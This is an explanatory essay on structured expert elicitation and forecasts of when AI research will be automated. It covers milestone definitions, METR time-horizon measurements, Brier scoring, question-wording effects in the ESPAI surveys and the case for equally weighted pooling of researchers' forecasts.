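# Structured expert elicitation and forecasts of when AI research will be automated

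## What is being forecast, and what makes a probability forecast good

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of building and improving AI: choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. AI systems already do part of this work at the leading companies, but AI researchers' estimates of when they will do all of it range over decades. No experiment can determine the date in advance, so most published forecasts are based on asking people. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities for uncertain quantities and combining them by a stated rule. Risk analysts use it when data are scarce but someone still has to make a decision, for example to estimate how often a part of a nuclear plant will fail.

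### The milestones

A milestone is a defined event in AI capability whose date people forecast. "Automated AI research" covers several milestones, so two people who give dates ten years apart may be forecasting different events.

The lowest-level milestones are single tasks. An AI system might fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples so that it does a particular job well. It might replicate a paper, rebuilding an experiment from the published description and getting the same result. Or it might run a whole study, from the research question to the written-up finding. In a sense, this last milestone has already been reached. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review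 at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Whether that counts depends on how the milestone is defined, because a workshop is an easier venue than the main conference, and one accepted paper is weak evidence that the pipeline could produce a second. Anyone forecasting a task milestone needs to know the standard of success, how often the system must meet it, and how much help people may give.

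OpenAI has named two higher levels of automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an "automated research intern" as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. An "automated AI researcher" would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Unlike the intern, it would presumably have to find its own well-defined tasks. OpenAI doesn't specify a required success rate for either system.

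The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress with a quantitative model, uses a different milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI project, so that the project could do without its entire coding staff. It must handle even the hardest coding jobs, but it doesn't need to judge which research questions are worth pursuing. OpenAI's "intern" may fail at much of the coding and still be useful for analysing results. A company could reach either one first, so the milestones are only roughly in order.

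The most demanding forecasting target is automation of the whole occupation of AI researcher, leaving nothing that only a person can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. A system that does the middle four but leaves people to decide what to work on has not automated the occupation. The job also changes as machines take over parts of it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human effort to shift toward checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly, which was a small part of the job a few years ago. A forecaster must also know whether the question is about when machines *could* do the job or when companies will let them.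 The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the best-known survey of AI researchers on such dates, asks when machines could do it.

### Why the dates matter

Unlike most automation, automated AI research can improve the systems that do the work. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which in turn builds better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for the case where this loop compresses years of advances into months or less. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level at research, with running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

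Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *r* is below 1, this makes progress fade after full automation; if *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace; above 1, it accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But experiments need computing power, a large training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, all of which could slow progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, which seems right, since nobody has yet observed *r* under full automation.

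Progress during an intelligence explosion would outrun ordinary lawmaking, so the same paper argues that governments have to prepare beforehand. Laboratories have to decide how much to spend on safety research and judge whether human reviewers can keep pace with what AI systems produce. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

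People making such decisions need a spread of probabilities over dates, because a single best-guess year is a poor guide. A minister who hears "2040" may reasonably do nothing for a while, but doing nothing looks much worse if the same expert also sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2028.

### Where automation stood in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of an automated research intern. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September report also indicates how much people still did. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

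A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. It estimated that in October agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise could come from people learning which ones to hand over.

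More than two months after declaring the intern goal met, OpenAI estimated the unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours at about one in three. This is consistent with the definition of the intern, which includes tasks of a few days but allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. But two people who had bet on the intern's arrival date would have had trouble settling the bet.

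Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the same conclusion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured improvement on Anthropic's benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged AI assistance the likely cause of most of the acceleration. However, there was no controlled comparison, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

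The most widely used yardstick of progress is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* grows:

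P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *b* controls how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. The chance of success on individual tasks of that length can differ from one half. One model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

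METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the longest horizons of public models on these tasks at up to 27 hours.

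METR's time horizon trend has held up better than the individual horizon values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

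The trend can be extended to estimate when models will reach a given task length, but not when AI research will be automated, because nobody knows what length of tidy, checkable task is equivalent to a researcher's job. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year in under two years. METR's staff also had models design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Forecasters must judge how much such gaps matter to get from these measurements to a date, and their forecasts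 differ largely because those judgements differ.

### Stating a forecast and scoring it

Experts express these judgements as subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief. If an expert gives a 30% chance that the automated AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028, the number can't be a frequency, because the event will happen once or never. One way to define the expert's degree of belief is by the price they would consider fair for a bet, in this case 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the system arrives by then.

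Experts often express uncertainty about a date as quantiles. A quantile is a value the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. For example, someone who gives 2027, 2032 and 2055 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a milestone thinks it has a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, a 50% chance before 2032, and a 95% chance before 2055. These are three points on a curve of rising probability over the years. A question can ask for the year that matches a given probability or the probability of arrival by a given year, and in principle both should produce the same curve.

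Good probability forecasts are calibrated and sharp. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely occur. Forecasts are sharp if they are concentrated, which means probabilities near 0 or 1 for yes-or-no questions and a narrow range for dates. A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions of the form "will any model reach this score on this test by December?", and five come out yes. Asha answers 50% to all ten. Boris answers 80% to five of them, of which four come out yes, and 20% to the other five, of which one does. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Boris's answers help a reader predict which scores will be reached.

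A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the best-known one in 1950. His score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Questions | Came true | Sum of squared errors |
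|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 |
| Boris | 80% | 5 | 4 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Boris | 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |

Asha's Brier score is 2.50/10 = 0.25 and Boris's is 1.60/10 = 0.16. If Boris had rounded the same hunches to 100% and 0%, he would have received no penalty on eight questions and a full point on each of the other two, for a score of 0.20. That would still beat Asha's score because his hunches were informative, but overconfidence would have removed part of his advantage.

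The squaring matters. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Let someone believe *p* and state *q*. The expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. Leave out the squares and honesty stops paying. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would train people to exaggerate.

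Judging forecasters this way requires many questions whose answers are known. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% five times will see exactly four of the five events happen only about 41% of the time, so a short record can make a forecaster look better or worse than they are. Such questions are even scarcer for automated AI research. The most important milestone is a single event that has not happened, so no one can compute a Brier score for it. OpenAI's date for the research intern has arrived, but that was a goal the company could work toward, and the company itself declared it met.

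Surveyed academics, company executives and professional forecasters all give dates for the automation of AI research, and readers need a way to judge whose dates to believe before the event. The classical model, developed by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, tests experts on other questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, and gives more weight to those who do well. Other people would weight every researcher equally, have experts debate before they answer, or replace the experts' dates with a model's estimate.

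## How the wording of a question changes AI researchers' answers

Every method of using experts starts from their answers, so it matters whether rewording a question changes the date an AI researcher gives. The best evidence comes from ESPAI, a survey run by AI Impacts, which words questions about the same milestones in several ways and randomly assigns respondents to them. In the 2023 survey, one change of wording doubled the expected wait for human-level AI, and another moved the date from 2047 to 2116.

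### How the survey works

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts paid each respondent $50 for about 15 minutes' work. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025, with fuller results from 2022 alongside those from 2023.

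AI Impacts received responses from 15% of the people it invited, so its sample may be biased. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. This bias could shift the overall forecast dates, but it can't explain the effects of wording, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents from a single pool to different wordings.

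Half of the respondents got fixed-years questions throughout, and the other half got fixed-probabilities questions. Separately, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, each person saw four of 39 tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. AI Impacts also tested its new questions in interviews with researchers and students, so careless drafting is unlikely to explain the wording effects described below.

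Many respondents probably worked out their answers as they took the survey, since only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The cleanest test uses two kinds of question that should give the same curve of probability over time. A fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will take for the chance that a milestone has been reached to hit 10%, 50% and 90%. A fixed-years question asks how likely the milestone is to be reached by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. For HLMI the last date was 40 years away because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

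Grace and colleagues found that people who got fixed-probabilities questions gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years from 2023, while those who got fixed-years questions put the same chance at 2057, 34 years away. The commonly quoted date of 2047 comes from giving the two halves of the sample equal weight. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so chance in one sample doesn't explain the difference.

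Nobody in the fixed-years half actually named a 50% year. The researchers derived it by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves, and one might suspect that the fitting created the gap. The raw answers rule this out. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers that people typed in and reported the medians:

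| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

People's raw answers, before any curve-fitting, already differed by a factor of two depending on the question's wording. The typical respondent to a fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical respondent to a fixed-years question gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

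The effect also appears for single occupations. When AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier, compared with the roughly half expected if the wording made no difference.

Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and nobody can check until the milestones are reached. The effect of the wording is large compared with the changes the survey is meant to detect. The two versions differed by 17 years in 2023, while the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

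The change over time still seems real. Even the half asked about fixed years gave 34 years, which was shorter than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. Comparisons between rounds are therefore reasonably reliable if the wording stays the same, and much more reliable than any single date.

### Every task or every job

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is far bigger. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions included instructions to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

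Grace and colleagues give these combined dates for the three surveys:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for a 50% chance of FAOL was 77 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. The journal version gives 2136 rather than 2138 for FAOL in the 2016 survey, which doesn't change the pattern.

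On the natural reading of the definitions, the order is backwards. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. HLMI therefore implies FAOL. FAOL might come first, since some tasks may not belong to anyone's job, but it can't come later. The probability of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year.

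The exact size of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is uncertain because it depends on extrapolation. People who got fixed-years questions about FAOL gave it a median chance of 10% within 50 years, the furthest date they were asked about, so their 50% year depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the curve for FAOL didn't reach 80% until 2843, a date that surely no respondent had in mind. But the gap also appears without extrapolation, since people who named years directly gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL.

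The gap may have several explanations other than inconsistent reasoning. One is that the HLMI question had a preamble telling people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question did not. Respondents might have expected a war or other catastrophe to hold AI back, but they would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the gap. In Adamczewski's rerun, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. If the preamble were the only difference, respondents would need to see roughly a 60% chance that some disruption blocks the milestone before then. They would also have to think of this possibility themselves, since those who got the FAOL question never saw the preamble.

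The order of the questions may better explain why respondents gave a later date for FAOL than for HLMI. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. Then they had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen. By the time they were asked about "all occupations", they had a hard case in mind and had probably noticed that FAOL can't come before the hardest job is automated. People who got the HLMI question hadn't first considered specific jobs, and "every task" may have made them think of something more like a typical task. If so, the later FAOL date is the more considered one, which is a problem for anyone who quotes the HLMI date of 2047. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the FAOL question without the preceding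 questions about jobs.

Respondents may also have taken the question to be partly about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and many people would expect laws, habits and customers to keep humans employed long after machines could replace them. The instruction to think about feasibility was meant to prevent this reading, but Grace and colleagues concede that some people may have missed it. They also suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may think of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. Or "task" may suggest something short and well specified, while a job includes vague responsibilities that nobody would list as tasks.

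No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, and the authors say they don't know what explains the gap. The question order and the different readings of "task" and "occupation" seem the most plausible, and several causes could contribute.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward unchanged gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, which Grace and colleagues compare with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The result seems to support the earlier HLMI date, but only weakly, because a single area of AI should reach human level before all of them do, and progress may be slower in the last stretch than in the first.

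Most readers hear only AI researchers' answer to the HLMI question, which produced the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

### The dates for AI research itself

ESPAI has no single question about automated AI research, but it has several that bear on it. Here they are in order of their 50% dates in the 2023 survey:

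| Milestone | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | Download an open model and improve its score on a set benchmark, from a one-sentence instruction | By 2028 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | Repeat a study from a leading conference to the standard of a reproducibility contest | 2035 |
| Run a study and write the paper | Go from a one-sentence research question to a paper that a leading conference could accept | 2042 |
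| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researcher | Do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people | After 2050 |
| FAOL | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The order of the first three tasks makes sense, since fine-tuning is a routine part of research, replication requires more of that work, and a new study requires nearly all of it. It's also reasonable for the occupation to come later than the paper, because a researcher has to find the research question too, and because the standards differ. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of trying, at whatever cost, but an occupation counts only when machines can do it more cheaply than people.

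Respondents gave a later 50% date for automating the occupation of AI researcher than for any of the 39 tasks. They put the slowest task, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, 27 years away, which places the occupation after 2050. That is later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines can supposedly do every task, including AI research, better and more cheaply than human workers. They also dated the automation of surgeons later than HLMI. The inconsistency therefore appears in two of the four named occupations, even before considering the labour market as a whole. Difficulty imagining some exotic last job can't explain the answer for AI researchers, since respondents were dating the automation of their own occupation.

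AI researchers may well think their own job is one of the hardest to automate. When AI Impacts asked them for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs (91 mentions), ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56). This could reflect their knowledge of what the work involves or the ordinary tendency to see one's own work as special, and the survey data can't distinguish between the two.

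The forecast date for automating AI researchers' work was also unstable. Among respondents asked fixed-probabilities questions, it moved about 22 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 35 years. This calculation excludes the most extreme answers. On the same measure, the date for HLMI moved about 12 years earlier, and the date for truck drivers hardly moved. The fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers was also the most skipped opinion question in the survey, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

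It is also unclear what respondents expected to follow from automated research. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct, in a version where technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who rated it, 9% answered "quite likely", 20% "likely", 24% about even, 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". A different group gave a median chance of 20% that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years.

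These answers are compatible with one another, since five years lies between two and thirty. They have barely changed since 2016, unlike the predicted dates. But they are hard to reconcile with the date predicted for automating the job of AI researcher. The feedback loop depends on machines doing nearly all the research. If HLMI arrives while people are still better or cheaper at AI research, as that date implies, either the loop would start later or the speed-up would need another cause.

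A third group gave a median chance of 60% that machines *vastly* better than people at all professions would exist within thirty years of HLMI. FAOL requires less, because "better and more cheaply" is enough. So this group thought it more likely than not that machines would exceed what FAOL requires within thirty years of HLMI, while the direct questions put HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart. The comparison is rough, because HLMI's date is so uncertain and different people answered each question. Even so, someone who needs a date for automated AI research could take 2042, 2047 or some year after 2050 from the same survey, depending on which question seemed most relevant.

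### Shares, odds and probabilities

Wording can also mislead the people who report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions about AI in repeated rounds. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. This presumably made the question possible to score, since votes can be counted and no authority will rule on whether progress was "moderate".

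The Institute first reported the answers as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios. Critics objected in 2025 that a scenario only has to match reality better than the other two, so a high figure for the slow scenario doesn't mean that experts expect its details to come true. It would still be the nearest match if progress fell far short of everything it describes. Critics also objected that the panelists had not stated probabilities at all. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees a 51% chance that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario. That person should answer 30%, which doesn't directly show how likely they think slow progress is.

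Suppose two panelists both answer 30% for the slow scenario. Carla expects the panel to be split whatever happens, with about three in ten members choosing slow, and she thinks slow has almost no chance of winning the most votes. Deepak expects the outcome to be so obvious by 2030 that everyone votes the same way, and he sees a 30% chance that they all choose slow. Only Deepak's answer can be read as a probability, but the two answers look identical in the results.

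The Institute accepted the criticism and revised its report, but it is harder to know how much the original description distorted people's picture of expert opinion. One defender of the survey argued that other LEAP questions allowed panelists to forecast very low capabilities, so if the scenario question had seriously distorted their answers, those answers should be inconsistent with their other forecasts. This comparison is a fair test of whether the three scenarios pushed panelists toward high expectations, but it doesn't justify treating a predicted share of votes as a probability.

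The largest wording effect in this area comes from a survey of the public about the risk of human extinction. In 2023, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower, by a factor of almost a million, than those of people who got a different version of the question. Because the examples were introduced together with a new answer format, either one could have caused the difference.

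ESPAI's own extinction questions didn't include example odds, and their medians were 5% or 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to think respondents meant what they wrote. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. And people who had thought more about the social effects of very capable machines gave slightly higher figures, though one might expect more thought to lower them by prompting comparisons with risks like lightning and plane crashes.

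The argument about whole numbers is convincing against rounding, but weaker against the possibility that a percentage scale suggests an answer of a few per cent to people with no firm view. AI Impacts also points out that only one study has found the effect, and that nobody knows whether people answer more accurately when given examples. The danger is smaller for dates, because most ESPAI timing questions concern probabilities between 10% and 90%, where no answer can be wrong by a factor of a million. A question about the chance of automated AI research within the next year or two could be more susceptible to the effect.

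### Framing, ambiguity and disagreement

Two researchers may give different dates because they disagree about AI, because they understood the question differently, or because the form of the question made their answers differ even though they understood it in the same way. ESPAI's results contain all three kinds of difference, and separating them takes some care.

The difference between answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions is a framing effect in the strict sense, because both versions ask about the same event with the same definition, and respondents were randomly assigned to one or the other. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to classify. If respondents took "every task" and "every occupation" to mean the same thing, it's a framing effect. If they took only one of them to include physical work or adoption by employers, the wording was ambiguous, and their answers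 may be sensible replies to a question that AI Impacts didn't mean to ask. The LEAP scenario question was worded clearly enough, and the mistake there was in how the Institute labelled the answers.

Respondents disagreed widely even when they saw exactly the same wording, which suggests that some of the disagreement is real. The respondent at the 15th percentile put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10%, while the respondent at the 85th percentile put it at 95%. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, respondents at those percentiles said 7 and 50 years. For FAOL, one large group of fitted curves gives a probability close to 0% by 2100, and another gives a probability close to 100%. Some of the spread is related to background, as people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else.

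AI researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. When AI Impacts asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

But some of the spread could be noise. If two people would each say 2040 today and 2060 next week, a difference between their answers isn't a meaningful disagreement. Adamczewski notes that because the answers are so sensitive to wording, a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of divided. Checking whether individuals are inconsistent would require asking the same person both versions of the question. AI Impacts avoided this to spare people confusion, so its survey can show inconsistency across the group but not within any one person.

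Some respondents plainly misread the timing questions. The preprint reports that 196 gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of the milestone within 20 years than within 10. This is impossible, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The journal version gives the number as 206 people and 555 answers, about 7% of those who answered the timing questions and 3% of the answers. Some of these people gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests that they were dividing the future into periods and estimating the chance that the milestone would arrive in each. The researchers removed the impossible answers, but they could not detect people who misread the question in the same way and gave rising probabilities.

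There is also a little evidence from asking the same people twice. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers and recontacted some who had taken part in 2016 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Among those recontacted, the 50% year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the new sample as a whole showed no significant change from 2016. People may have had good reasons to change their minds over three years, so this isn't proof of noise. Still, individual forecasts can change a good deal while the average stays steady.

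Sharper definitions can reduce ambiguity, and would probably narrow the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). They wouldn't change the fixed-years effect, in which respondents give different forecasts when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year that matches a given probability, because both questions already use the same definition. To address that effect, an interviewer could show respondents the probability curve their answers imply and ask them to correct it, which is hard to do in an online survey with thousands of participants. Real disagreement between respondents doesn't need correcting, and a summary that removed it would hide information.

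### Whether researchers should answer such questions at all

Some critics go further and argue that AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. On this view, framing effects are a sign that the experts don't know the answer and are relying on cues in the wording, since people who knew it would give the same answer however the question was worded.

AI Impacts itself lists inconsistency between framings among the survey's most serious weaknesses, and sees little reason to think that the forecasts are highly reliable. It gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people often used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about catastrophe, and the survey showed this to be false. Second, guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology has to guess how it will develop, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people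 are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. AI Impacts agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better where one exists.

The first argument is sound, but it concerns attitudes and doesn't support any particular date. The second does apply to dates, but the government must still pick a number, and the same pool of researchers supplied both 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the group's combined answer to any one version is not an accurate guide.

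## The case for pooling many researchers equally

Unreliable answers can still be worth collecting, because if a thousand researchers make different errors, their average answer may be much more accurate than most of the individual ones. AI Impacts relies on this when it surveys as many researchers as it can reach and weights every answer equally.

Grace and colleagues claim only that people who know the technology and have watched it develop are among the best placed to guess where it is going, not that they are skilled forecasters. Equal weights also save the analyst from having to decide whom to believe. Anyone can check who belongs in the pool, because membership requires a 2022 publication at one of six venues. The obvious reasons for favouring some members over others also make little difference to the forecasts. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the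 dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though each comparison included only a little over 200 people. Respondents who had published at the two venues covered by the 2022 survey differed from the others by about three months on HLMI and five months on the occupation of AI researcher. They differed by six years on full automation of labor (FAOL), but that date is very uncertain anyway.

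### Which errors averaging removes

Suppose each researcher's date is wrong by an amount *b* that everyone shares, plus an error of their own. If the individual errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ², then the expected squared error of the average of *n* answers is

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Only the variance shrinks as more people answer. If the shared error is 15 years and the individual errors are typically 20, one researcher would typically miss by 25 years, the average of 25 researchers by 15.5, and the average of 1,714 researchers (the number who gave usable answers about HLMI) by 15.0. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few dozen people.

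Individual errors include typos, unusual readings of the question, and the influence of a paper someone has just read. Shared errors arise when something pushes most people the same way, such as reading the same news, working in the same research culture, or answering the same question wording. Asking ten times as many people would measure the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers more precisely, but wouldn't remove it.

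Pooling also has an advantage that doesn't depend on independent errors. Let *p*ᵢ be each person's probability that a milestone arrives by some year, *p̄* the average of those probabilities, and *o* the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

(*p̄* − *o*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The left side is the Brier penalty for the pooled forecast. It cannot exceed the members' average penalty, and it falls further below that average the more the members disagree. But the pool may do worse than its best members, and it will be badly wrong if everyone is badly wrong in the same direction.

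Recent experience suggests that forecasters often make the same errors about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Adding more researchers to such a pool would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the shared mistake.

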